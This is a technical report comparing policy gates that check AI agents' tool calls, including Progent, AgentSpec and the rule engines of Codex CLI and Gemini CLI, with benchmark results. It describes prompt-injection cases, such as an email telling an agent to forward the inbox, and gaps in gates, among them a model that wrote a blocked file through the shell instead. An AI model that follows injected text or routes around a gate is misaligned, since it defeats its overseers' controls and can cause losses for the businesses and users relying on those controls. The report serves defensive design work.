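# Open-source policy gates for the tool calls of AI agents: nine cases compared

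## What a policy gate for tool calls is

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model and software tools in a loop to reach some goal. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The program then runs that function. A *policy gate* is ordinary code that reads each tool call before it runs and allows it, refuses it or holds it for a person to review, according to rules written beforehand. No language model takes part in the decision. The gate is *deterministic*, meaning that the same request always gets the same verdict under the same rules and recorded state.

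A policy gate is attractive because a company can work out its possible losses without having to analyze the model. Brooker's *Agent Safety is a Box* gives the example of refunds. If code outside the agent caps each refund at the purchase price and permits one refund per order, the company knows the most it can pay out, even if someone tricks the model.

### From the model's output to the effect

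A customer-service agent might have three tools: `get_customer` returns a customer's record, `issue_refund` pays money back and `send_email` sends a message. The program around the model, or *agent harness*, gives the model a list of these tools, each with a name, a prose description and a schema for its arguments. Tool authors usually write the schema in JSON Schema, a notation for specifying which fields data must have and which values they may take. When a customer asks for a refund, the model produces a tool name and arguments. The harness parses them and either runs the tool or passes the request to a separate server.

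Many agents reach such servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In the syntax of Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification page for tool calls, a refund request might look like this (an illustration, without the metadata that a real request must carry):

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
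    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": { "customer_id": "C-1042", "amount": 250 }
  }
}
```

The server runs the function, which moves the money, and returns the result to the harness. The harness adds the result to the model's input for the next step. The tool name and its arguments are the useful part of the call for a gate. The general term is *structured intent*, a machine-readable description of the proposed action. Some gates instead read a whole plan or a list of effects on the operating system.

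MCP has no built-in check on whether a given agent may make a given call with given arguments, as Microsoft noted when it introduced its own gate. The specification recommends but does not require that a person always be able to deny a call. Tools can also carry annotations such as `readOnlyHint`, but a March post from Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. The post advises developers to rely on deterministic controls for safety guarantees.

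A gate can stand in three places along this path. The simplest is inside the agent program, where the harness calls the gate just before it runs a tool. The gate then has the tool name and arguments, and the developer can also give it the user's task and the conversation so far. But it covers only the tools whose code calls it. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three command-line coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder even in the most permissive mode, but a shell command could write to the same path. In all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. Five runs is a small sample, but a scripted test without a model showed the same gap, so the gap comes from the harness rather than from one model's behavior.

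Developers can also place the gate between the agent and the tool server, as a proxy or gateway that reads the same call from outside the agent's process. Since July 2026, MCP requests over HTTP must carry the tool's name in a header, and the release post from Model Context Protocol (2026) presents this as a way for gateways to authorize calls directly. A gateway can use the header to decide whether the agent may call `issue_refund` at all, but not whether 250 dollars is too much, because the amount is in the body. A tool's author may copy an argument into a header, but the specification permits this for integers and not for JSON's general `number` type, so either the refund tool would have to express amounts in whole cents or the gateway would have to parse the body. A gateway also works only if the agent cannot bypass it. In the Amazon Web Services design that Brooker describes, the agent's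 runtime environment blocks network traffic to anywhere except the gateway.

The last place to put a gate is the operating system, where it checks file accesses, new processes and network connections. *Kairos* (2026) monitors the host's input and output, so its coverage does not depend on which interface the agent uses, whereas a monitor at the tool level receives only the actions that the agent declares. However, actions are harder to interpret at the operating-system level. A refund appears as an outgoing connection to a payment provider, and the figure 250 is somewhere in a stream of bytes that is normally encrypted. *Kairos* concedes that whether an effect is legitimate often depends on intent and on where data came from, and that a monitor that can only allow or block must err towards blocking honest work or letting attacks through.

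*AgentBouncer* (2026) also intercepts system calls. If its prepared profile does not cover a call, a language model judges whether the call is necessary and safe. This may well suit open-ended programming work, but it is not a policy gate in the sense used here, because a model reading text again decides whether to allow those calls.

### Why a rule in the prompt or the schema falls short

The easiest way to limit refunds is to write the limit into the agent's instructions. However, models may overlook or misread a rule even when nobody is attacking them. They are also open to *prompt injection*, in which a model takes text in a document, web page or tool result as an instruction. For example, the refund agent might follow an instruction that a customer wrote in a complaint.

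*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is hard to fix. In SQL injection, an older attack on databases, hostile input runs as a command. Programmers can prevent it because a database engine can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such division and only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C thinks the flaw may never have a complete fix, and advises designers to focus on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do.

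The available numbers are rough. Microsoft tested an agent whose only protection was safety instructions in its prompt. It ran 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, and reported a violation rate of 26.67%. It describes this as more than one in four adversarial scenarios, which would be 12 of the 45. The test was small and run in-house by a company that offers an alternative to prompt-based protection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email attack on ChatGPT, reported in 2025, that worked half the time in testing. Neither figure applies to today's models.

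Policy gates remain useful even as models improve, because a model that resists most attacks can still fail when an attacker tries again. OpenAI finds that models have become less vulnerable to crude injections, and it expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human agent would. It also compares an AI agent to a human support worker. Employers expect support workers to be misled now and then, so they use deterministic systems to cap the refunds that even good workers can give.

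Coding agents often read standing rules from a text file such as `CLAUDE.md`. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) object in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that enforcement then depends on the same model that a prompt injection may have compromised. They compare this to asking the agent to promise to behave.

A schema check is different because ordinary code performs it. *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Caldeira, 2026) describes a bank-transfer tool whose schema requires an approval code for any amount above 10,000 dollars. When the agent tried to transfer 12,500 dollars without the code, the server rejected the call and named the missing field. The agent then copied the code from its prompt, tried again and succeeded. In this demonstration the published schema contains the valid code, so a well-formed call proves only that the agent filled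 in the field. Caldeira therefore says a real bank should verify approvals on the server.

The refund request for 250 dollars is also well formed, and it might be proper for a supervisor. A tool author could write a maximum of 200 into the schema, which would then act as a small gate for that one rule. But a schema describes only the arguments of a single call. It doesn't record what the agent refunded this morning or where the text of an email came from.

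### The reference monitor

The standard for judging such checks comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which reports an expert panel's findings on how the US Air Force could safely let people with different security clearances share one computer. The panel assumed a malicious user with legitimate access who could run any program. It proposed the *reference monitor*, which checks every reference a program makes to other programs, data or devices against a list of what the user may do.

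A working reference monitor must be always invoked, tamper-proof, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. Without complete analysis and testing, nobody can know that the monitor works in every case.

Anderson applied these tests to a Honeywell computer of the day. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system's supervisor, which handled input and output for those programs, mostly ran with that check off. Counting the supervisor as part of the monitor would not have solved the problem, because with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

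Much like that supervisor, the shell tool in a coding agent is an authorized route around a check. Li and colleagues apply the three requirements to agents directly. Rules in a prompt fail all three because the model may not follow them, injected text arrives in the same input and can override them, and nobody can inspect a neural network well enough to verify their effect. Code that intercepts tool calls meets the requirements much better, but only for the paths it covers. In their most permissive mode, all three coding agents could also overwrite their own settings files, although the experiment did not show that the programs then adopted the changes. A gate whose rules are in a folder that the agent can edit is open to the same kind of tampering.

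*Agenra* (2026) describes a gate whose core has machine-checked proofs, but acknowledges that the proofs do not rule out every failure. Even a perfect monitor cannot enforce a requirement that the policy's author forgot. It may also follow its lookup rule correctly and still approve the wrong recipient if a compromised company directory returns a wrong address.

### Decisions, defaults and verdicts

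Security engineers separate the *decision point*, which evaluates the rules, from the *enforcement point*, which carries out the decision. The two may be in the same function or on different machines. The distinction matters because the rules have no effect if the component that runs the tool never requests a decision.

The usual verdicts are allow, deny and ask a person. Asking is popular and covers cases that no rule can settle, but people pay less attention as the prompts repeat. Wang and colleagues note that one programming task can trigger dozens of approval prompts, and they compare these to browser security warnings, which users clicked through more than 90% of the time without reading.

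Under *default deny*, the gate refuses anything that no rule allows, so a new tool on the server stays blocked until someone writes a rule for it. A gate *fails closed* if it blocks the action when it breaks or cannot decide. A gate can have either property without the other. Li and colleagues tested whether the model-based permission monitors of Claude Code and Codex CLI fail closed by giving them malformed replies, empty replies, errors, dropped connections or no reply at all. All ten combinations of monitor and fault blocked the action, though only after one to three minutes of retries.

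Finally, a *stateless* rule looks at one request alone, while a *stateful* rule also uses what happened before.

### Three rules for a refund agent

The customer-service agent gets three rules:

- **Rule A:** no refund above 200 dollars.
- **Rule B:** no more than 500 dollars refunded in total in any 24 hours.
- **Rule C:** nothing read from a customer record goes to an address outside the company.

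A gate can check rule A from the request alone, because the amount is one of the request's arguments. Rule B requires a history of earlier refunds, because three refunds of 200 dollars each satisfy rule A, and only a running total shows that the third goes over the limit. Rule C requires the origin of the data, because the text of an email does not show whether the agent copied a phone number from the record or from the customer's message.

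Rule B has some awkward details. If the gate admits a refund and the payment system then times out, nobody knows whether the money left. *Agenra* counts every admitted attempt against the quota whatever its outcome, which keeps the total within the limit but may block a legitimate refund later. The gate also needs its own clock. In experiments by Li and colleagues, agents accepted a forged time from a tool in all 15 runs, so a gate that relied on the agent for the time could start a new day early. Because MCP dropped protocol-level sessions in July 2026, a gate in front of a tool server also has to keep its own running total and tie it to an identity.

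A crude version of rule C, which is easy to write, blocks all outside email once the agent has called `get_customer`. That is nearly useless for this agent, because it must email customers, who are outside the company. A precise version would allow a stock sentence such as "your refund is on its way" but block the same message if it also included a phone number from the customer's record. This requires tracking data from the tool that returned it to the tool that sends it, for example with information-flow labels, which stay attached to the data and record its source.

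In this report, a *reference implementation* is public code that shows how a design or specification works, whether or not it is fit for production. A specification without code does not qualify. The gate's decision must be deterministic and come before the tool call takes effect.

The same questions apply to all nine cases. Where does the gate sit, and how can a tool call bypass it? What structured intent does it read? Which of rules A, B and C can its language express? What has anyone measured, and what still gets through? What are its licence and maturity, and is all of the code public? The answers bear on two qualities that tend to conflict. *Flexibility* is how many legitimate tasks and kinds of rule a design can accommodate, and *enforceability* is how reliably a written rule holds for everything the agent can do.

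## Progent and AgentSpec: rules checked inside the agent program

Two university projects put the gate in the agent's own program, just before a tool runs. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks every call that its permission list does not allow. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a language for writing rules that interrupt an agent in specified situations and otherwise let it continue. Both teams have put their code on GitHub and have tried having a language model write the rules.

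### How Progent checks a call

A Progent rule names one tool and either allows or forbids calls to it when the arguments meet certain conditions. A condition can compare numbers, look for a value in a list, match text against a pattern or measure the length of a list. A rule can join conditions with "and", "or" and "not". Each rule also has a fallback that, after a refusal, ends the run, lets the user decide or sends the agent a message in place of the tool's result. In an earlier version of the paper, each rule also had a priority number. The latest version instead ranks whole policies, so that a company's rules can come before a developer's.

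In the notation of the earlier version, rule A and a permission for one customer might look like this (an illustration):

```
forbid issue_refund
  when { not (amount <= 200) }
  fallback return "Refunds above 200 dollars are not allowed."
  priority 2

allow issue_refund
  when { customer_id == "C-1042" }
  fallback return "This refund is outside the current task."
  priority 1
```

Suppose the agent asks to refund 250 dollars to customer C-1042. Progent picks out the rules for `issue_refund` and sorts them by priority, with forbid rules ahead of allow rules when priorities are equal. It then fills in the arguments of the call. The first rule whose conditions hold decides the outcome. Here the forbid rule applies, so Progent blocks the refund and returns the message to the agent. A refund of 150 dollars to the same customer matches only the allow rule, so it runs. A refund of 150 dollars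 to anyone else matches neither rule, so Progent refuses it by default.

In the latest version of Progent, a standing limit has to be a forbid rule, even though the system refuses by default. This is because Progent turns to the next policy down whenever the higher one has no matching rule. If the company's policy allowed refunds up to 200 dollars but didn't forbid larger ones, a request for 250 would match nothing there and go on to the policy for the current task, which might allow it.

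The default fallback message contains the reason for the refusal and a request to try other tools or parameters. This helps an honest agent finish its work. But an agent that is refused a $250 refund may then try two refunds of $125, and rule A permits both.

### Rules for a single task

A fixed policy must permit every tool that some task might require, so it allows more than most tasks need. For example, an agent answering a question about opening hours does not need `issue_refund`. Progent therefore adds a policy that a language model writes for each task. The model receives the user's request and the list of tools, and proposes the tools and argument values that the task needs. It does this before reading any email, web page or tool result, so text that an attacker planted there cannot influence its proposal.

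The user's request often leaves out what the agent will need. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes permissions to read emails, look up the Slack account and send a Slack message. Once the agent has found the account name, the model restricts messages to that name. But one of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. The model will propose permission to send email if the injection fools it.

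Progent asks the model for updates in two steps. It first asks whether the latest tool call could require new permissions, without including the tool's result. It sends a second prompt only if the model answers yes. That prompt includes the result, which may contain an attacker's text.

The later version of Progent then checks each proposed update with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. In effect, the solver searches for a call that the new policy P′ would allow and the old policy P would refuse. If there is no such call, then

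A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

where A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows. Progent applies such a change automatically. It is a narrowing, like a cut in the refund limit from 200 dollars to 40. If the solver does find such a call, the change is an expansion and needs approval. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee *monotonic confinement*: between approvals, the set of permitted calls can shrink but cannot grow.

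This is more flexible than a fixed rule file, and it can also take permissions away. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security*, Wang and colleagues observe that "always allow" clicks in today's products keep expanding an agent's permissions, with no principled way to reduce them. Progent's narrowing updates remove permissions without asking anyone.

The drawback is that the rules now depend on a model. Progent's verdict is deterministic for a given policy, but two runs of the same request may get different policies. The guarantee also starts from the first policy, so the solver won't catch the problem if the model makes that policy too broad. Someone also has to judge the expansions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that an attack hidden in a tool result may lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its constraints. The solver prevents this from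 happening silently, but it cannot determine whether an expansion came from Alice's to-do list or from the attacker's email. Developers can have Progent approve all expansions, deny them all, approve them only for trusted tools, or send them to a person.

### How AgentSpec interrupts an agent

An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement action. One of the paper's own rules concerns bank transfers:

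```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check
    !is_to_family_member
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is an event, here the agent's attempt to use the `Transfer` tool. It can also be a change in the agent's environment or the end of a task. The check lists predicates, which are functions that return true or false, and the exclamation mark means "not". If every predicate is true, AgentSpec carries out the enforcement action, which here is to ask the user to confirm any transfer to someone outside the family. A rule can also stop the run, perform a predefined action or tell a language model to re-examine the plan. A rule that uses the last option is not a policy gate, because a model chooses what happens.

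Wang and colleagues built AgentSpec on LangChain, a widely used framework for programs that call language models. LangChain's `iter_next_step` function handles the agent's loop. AgentSpec intercepts it before an action runs, after a result comes back and when the agent finishes.

Rule A needs a rule and a short Python function (an illustration):

```
rule @cap_refund
trigger issue_refund
check
    refund_over_200
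enforce
    stop
end
```

```python
def refund_over_200(user_input, tool_input, earlier_steps):
    return tool_input["amount"] > 200
```

The number 200 is in the Python function, not in the rule. This makes AgentSpec more flexible than Progent, because a Python function can compute almost anything and query a database. But a solver cannot in general compare two sets of Python functions the way it compares two Progent policies, and a reviewer has to read the code as well as the rules.

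Both `stop` and `user_inspection` have drawbacks for this agent. `stop` ends the whole run, so a customer who asks for too much also loses help with everything else. `user_inspection` lets the run continue, but a person can then approve the 250 dollars, which rule A forbids.

AgentSpec allows an action when no rule applies to it, unlike Progent, which denies by default. The agent could therefore use a new tool for issuing store credit until someone wrote a rule for it.

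### What the tests measured

*AgentDojo* (2024) is a benchmark of 97 realistic user tasks and 629 security test cases. The agent uses simulated email, banking, travel and chat tools, and some of the data it reads contains injected instructions. As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains, ordinary code then checks whether the attack succeeded, for instance whether money moved.

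Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, using an August 2024 version of GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the rules. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and in 1.0% with Progent. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that Progent lowered task completion from 79.4% to 76.3%. On a second benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

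GPT-4o is an old model, so the drop from 39.9% probably overstates what Progent would add to a current agent. Against Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, only 6.8% of the attacks succeeded with no defence, and 0.5% with Progent.

In the main tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's guarantee did not contribute to the 1.0% figure. Most of the protection came from the first policy, since attack success was already 2.5% with updates switched off. Shi and colleagues also tried injections that told the rule-writing model to permit the attacker's tools, and these raised attack success only slightly.

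In another test, a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, and no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the workload was light. However, Shi and colleagues assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would reject any expansion that added an attacker's address, which a tired employee might fail to do.

The Progent paper's evaluation also left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent does not try to stop attacks that stay within the task's permissions. The refund agent has the same gap, because a customer who lies convincingly about a broken kettle can get a $200 refund without breaking rule A.

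Yu and colleagues reran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with Gemma 4 26B, a smaller open-weight model, as both agent and rule writer. The results were worse:

| Banking tasks | No defence | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 46.5% | 5.6% |
| Tasks completed, no attack | 79.2% | 62.5% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 64.9% | 52.1% |

Yu and colleagues used only 16 user tasks and were comparing Progent with their own gate, which compiles rules from a company's written policy. But their explanation of the failures is convincing. All 16 successful attacks came from requests that did not name the recipient's account, such as "pay the bill, like last month". Four of them involved refund tasks, where the agent had to find the recipient in the transaction history. A policy based on the user's request cannot restrict an argument that the request leaves open, so the attacker's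 account number got through. A stronger rule-writing model might help, but it would lack the same information.

Progent's main overhead is extra model calls. It uses one to write the first policy, another after each tool call to decide whether the policy might need an update, and another to write any update. AgentSpec's checks add much less overhead if people have written the rules beforehand. They took under three milliseconds on average, in agent runs that lasted about 10 to 25 seconds.

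Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on different problems, so its results aren't comparable with Progent's. They gave a programming agent directly harmful instructions from a dataset with 30 cases in each of 25 risk categories, and wrote the rules from descriptions of those risks. They report that AgentSpec intercepted over 90% of unsafe executions. By their own counts, it flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run (79%). The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the requested flaw. Reviewers then let 58 of the flagged programs run because they were harmless.

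In tests with a simulated household robot, AgentSpec stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, while the completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. It also prevented all traffic violations in eight driving scenarios. These results show that a knowledgeable author can write rules for known dangers, but they do not measure resistance to prompt injection.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write the rules. Unlike Progent's task policies, these were general rules for a whole domain. They caught 87.26% of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some rules were too narrow, covering only the sensitive files that appeared in the examples. Others were too broad. When asked to prevent harmful spills, the model banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

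For the household robot, the AgentSpec paper reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. Precision normally means the share of alarms that are correct, and recall the share of dangers that the rules catch. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* therefore interprets the recall figure to mean that the rules missed nearly 30% of necessary constraints. But the AgentSpec paper also reports that the rules stopped 95.56% of risky scenarios, which would make that figure the recall. Because the two descriptions conflict, the 70.96% figure is weak evidence of how much model-written rules miss.

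### Running totals and customer records

Progent's conditions refer only to the arguments of the current call, so a Progent rule cannot add up earlier refunds as rule B requires. In the earlier version of the paper, developers can write their own code to update the policy, and that code could keep the total and lower the limit after each refund. Once the agent had paid out 400 dollars, the code would cap the next refund at 100, and Progent would enforce that cap. Under the later version's check, raising the limit again the next day would count as an expansion.

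AgentSpec's rules can use the history of a run, though published accounts disagree about this. Wang and colleagues define a predicate as a function of the user's input and the *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions so far, although one passage mentions only the current state and action. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), which replayed recorded agent runs through AgentSpec, confirms that the predicates receive the original request, the current action and the preceding steps. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that some rule engines of this type keep state, and that enough custom code can check a finite history. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a monitor that checks whole sequences of calls, therefore goes too far in stating that AgentSpec, like Progent, lacks the memory for rules that span earlier events.

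So AgentSpec has access to earlier steps, but its rule language has no way to express "earlier" or "in total". The developer has to do that in Python, as in this predicate for rule B (an illustration):

```python
def refunds_over_500(user_input, tool_input, earlier_steps):
    paid = sum(action.tool_input["amount"]
               for action, result in earlier_steps
               if action.tool == "issue_refund")
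    return paid + tool_input["amount"] > 500
```

This function counts only the refunds in the current run. If the company starts a new run for each customer, every conversation gets its own 500-dollar limit. To enforce the limit over 24 hours, the function would have to read a shared record of payments. It would also have to reserve the money in that record before each refund, or two copies of the agent could both refund the last 100 dollars. AgentSpec can enforce rule B, but the developer must build most of the mechanism. Languages with temporal rules, covered in a later section, make such conditions part of the policy itself.

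Rule C is harder for both. A Progent rule can block all outside email, or only outside emails whose text matches a phone number pattern. The narrower rule would block a harmless message that repeats a number the customer just typed, and it would miss a number written out in words.

An AgentSpec predicate can do somewhat better by looking up the earlier result of `get_customer` and searching the outgoing email for any value from that record. This would let "your refund is on its way" through and catch a copied phone number. But the predicate only compares text, so it would miss a private note from the record if the model paraphrased it.

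Li and colleagues' tests of VIGIL suggest how much this limitation matters. Of the 152 recorded agent runs they used, 72 broke a rule, typically through the order of steps or the data passed between them. AgentSpec caught 34 of the 72, Progent 40 and VIGIL 69. Of the 80 harmless runs, AgentSpec blocked 12, Progent 47 and VIGIL 8. Progent blocked so many because the written policies rarely listed every safe command and its allow list refused the rest. Li and colleagues set up the rival systems themselves, and AgentSpec's score depends on how much history its predicates use. On cases from AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation, AgentSpec and Progent each caught at least 95%.

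### A gate in the same process as the agent

A gate inside the agent program is easy to install, but making it meet Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor is hard. One requirement is that the gate must always run. In Progent's library mode, the developer wraps each tool in a function that checks the policy first, so any tool the developer forgets to wrap runs unchecked. AgentSpec depends on LangChain's loop, so its rules don't apply when code runs a tool outside that loop.

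A monitor must also be tamper-proof. In these designs the rules are ordinary data and functions in the program's memory. If a tool runs Python code in the same process, that code could in principle rewrite the policy, replace a predicate or call the unwrapped version of a tool. The published tests do not include such an attack. Progent's attackers planted text for the model to read, and AgentSpec's test cases were harmful requests. The risk is small for the refund agent, whose three tools do not run code, but serious for a programming agent.

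Tools that run code are also hard to check, because the structured intent is just a program in a text field. Wang and colleagues suggest detecting file deletion by searching for commands such as `os.system("rm")`, but Python offers many other ways to delete a file. They acknowledge that analyzing how data moves through the program would make their source-code checks more accurate. Even VIGIL, which runs outside the agent, missed a script that created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file within a single call, because neither step appeared as its own tool call.

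Progent also has a proxy mode that moves the gate into a separate process, so code in the agent's process can no longer rewrite the rules in memory. The user changes the agent's settings, but not its code, so that its traffic to the model and to MCP servers goes through Progent. But Shi and colleagues warn that the proxy cannot check built-in tools, which do not use MCP. Progent's library covers those tools but runs in the agent's process.

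The proxy is the better choice for the refund agent, provided that `issue_refund` runs on a separate server that the agent cannot reach directly. The agent's process also should not hold the payment provider's password. If it did, any code running there could pay out 250 dollars without making a tool call.

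## OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI: rule files for commands in coding agents

Coding agents do much of their work through one tool that runs shell commands, the commands a programmer types in a terminal. OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI both include a deterministic rule engine for these commands, and users write the rules in text files. Because the engine comes with the agent, nobody has to wrap each tool by hand, as Progent's library mode requires.

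Brethof AI's *Codex CLI review* notes that the code of Codex CLI is public under the Apache 2.0 licence, though OpenAI still labels the rules experimental. Brethof AI's *Gemini CLI review*, which tested version 0.64.0 in October 2026, reports that Gemini CLI has the same licence and weekly releases. Gemini CLI's future is less certain, because Google's *An important update* (2026) announced that it would stop serving individual accounts on 18 June, while business licences and paid API keys would continue to work. FOSS Force (2026) reports that the replacement, Antigravity CLI, is proprietary.

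### How Codex matches a command

Codex's rules determine which commands may run outside its sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. As OpenAI's *Rules* explains, Codex treats a command as a list of words and compares the first few with a pattern. The rule below lets the agent use GitHub's command-line program to view or list pull requests, which are proposed code changes (an illustration):

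```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]],
    decision = "allow",
    match = ["gh pr view 7888"],
    not_match = ["gh pr close 7888"],
)
```

If the agent wants to run `gh pr view 7888`, Codex splits the command into four words. The first two match the pattern's first two, and the third is one of the listed alternatives. The pattern ends there, so the fourth word can be anything. The rule matches, and Codex runs the command outside the sandbox without asking. The `match` and `not_match` lines are tests that Codex runs when it loads the file, so they catch mistakes in the pattern before the rule takes effect.

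A rule can also have the verdict `prompt`, which asks the user each time, or `forbidden`, which blocks the command. If several rules match, the strictest verdict applies. An allow rule therefore can't cancel a stricter one, and an administrator's ban holds whatever users add to their own files. The drawback is that nobody can forbid all `gh` commands except `gh pr view`.

Agents often join several commands into a short script. If the script consists of plain words and simple connectors such as `&&`, Codex splits it, checks each command separately, and applies the strictest verdict to the whole script. If it contains variables, wildcards, redirection or loops, Codex treats the entire script as one command. Rules that allow or forbid the individual commands inside it then don't match, so Codex relies on the sandbox and the approval prompt instead.

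### How Gemini CLI ranks its rules

Gemini CLI's rules cover every tool, not just the shell. Google's *Policy engine* describes them as entries in TOML, a simple format for settings files. A rule can match on the tool's name, the MCP server it belongs to, or a text pattern in its arguments. Its verdict is `allow`, `deny` or `ask_user`, and it has a priority from 0 to 999. These two rules cover the same GitHub command (an illustration):

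```toml
[[rule]]
toolName = "run_shell_command"
commandPrefix = "gh pr view"
decision = "allow"
priority = 200

[[rule]]
toolName = "run_shell_command"
commandPrefix = "gh"
decision = "deny"
priority = 100
```

When the agent tries to run `gh pr view 7888`, both rules match. Gemini CLI applies the higher-priority rule, so the command runs. `gh pr close 7888` matches only the lower-priority rule, so Gemini CLI blocks it. Codex's rules cannot express this kind of exception.

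A user can't outrank an administrator by choosing a bigger number, because Gemini CLI first adds a base for the rule's source:

final priority = base + priority / 1000

The base is 1 for built-in rules, 2 for extensions, 4 for users and 5 for administrators. The user's allow rule above therefore scores 4.200 and loses to an administrator's deny rule with priority 20, which scores 5.020. Base 3 is for rules stored in a project's folder, but Google currently disables those rules.

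On Linux and macOS, Gemini CLI ignores the rules in the standard administrators' folder unless the root account owns the folder and no other account can change it. This check stops an ordinary user from planting a fake company policy. But it fails open, because one wrong permission on the folder can switch off the real policy.

If nobody has written any rules, Gemini CLI's built-in rules let the agent read files but require confirmation before it writes a file or runs a shell command. When no user is present, as in an automated job, Gemini CLI treats an `ask_user` decision as a refusal.

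### What a command leaves out

A call to `issue_refund` contains the action and the amount. A shell command contains a program's name and its arguments, and the effects depend on the program. For example, an agent might run `python close_day.py` to settle a company's complaints for the day. The script may issue twenty refunds or none, but the structured intent contains only the name of the Python interpreter and the name of a file. The amounts are in the script or in the data it loads. If someone changes the script, the command and the verdict stay the same.

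The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's post *Introducing Prempti* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in Prempti, another tool that checks coding agents' calls. When an agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti receives the two commands but no information about what the program does. The post recommends monitoring the program's behavior inside the operating system. ActPlane and Tether, covered in a later section, evaluate commands by their effects.

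More detailed patterns don't solve this problem. A programming agent has to run tests, builds and scripts, so a useful rule file must permit some commands that execute whatever code is in the project. A rule for one tool also doesn't apply to the others. As in the *Ring-0 by Default* experiment, a ban on `write_file` doesn't stop a shell command from writing the same file, so other rules must restrict the shell.

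### The sandbox and the approval prompt

Codex makes up for much of this with its sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that, by default, commands have no network access and can write only to the project folder and temporary folders. These limits also apply to any program a command starts. Inside the sandbox, `close_day.py` could not reach a payment provider over the internet, whatever its code contained.

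In *Codex Source Dive (V)*, luna-shi, a blogger who read the source code, writes that the rules classify a command, the approval policy determines whether a person must review it, and the sandbox limits what it can access. By default, a command that no rule covers can run inside the sandbox, but the agent must ask before running it outside.

A command that matches an allow rule runs outside the sandbox without a prompt. A rule that allows `python` therefore exempts every Python program from the sandbox's file and network limits. OpenAI recommends using rules for specific exceptions instead of giving the agent broader access.

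The sandbox also makes the `.codex` folder inside a project read-only, so a sandboxed command can't rewrite the project's rules. Full-access mode lacks this protection because it has no sandbox.

The approval prompt is the weakest part because most requests are routine. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval, but a second model reviewed them instead, approving 713 and refusing 7. If its decisions were right, a person would have had to approve about a hundred harmless requests for each one worth stopping. The ratio depends on the task and the sandbox settings, but it helps explain why people stop reading the prompts.

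Codex users can now send these questions to such a model too. The reviewer considers the user's intentions, which a rule that matches the first words of a command cannot do. But it isn't a policy gate, and it missed about one in ten synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its task, for instance by deleting data. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to provide deterministic guarantees.

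### How "always allow" changes the rules

When a Codex user adds a command to the allow list, Codex writes a rule to `~/.codex/rules/default.rules`, and later runs skip the approval prompt. Codex may also propose the pattern for the rule, which OpenAI advises users to review carefully. A shorter pattern permits more commands, so approving `python` permits every Python script, while approving `python close_day.py` permits only that script.

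Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users in OpenAI's internal traffic allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approval prompts. These were users at an AI company, so ordinary users are unlikely to be more careful.

When a user clicks "Allow for all future sessions" in Gemini CLI, the permission applies in the current mode and in all more permissive ones. Permission granted in plan mode, which is read-only and the strictest mode, therefore applies most widely. Google reasons that someone who trusts a tool in plan mode must trust it everywhere.

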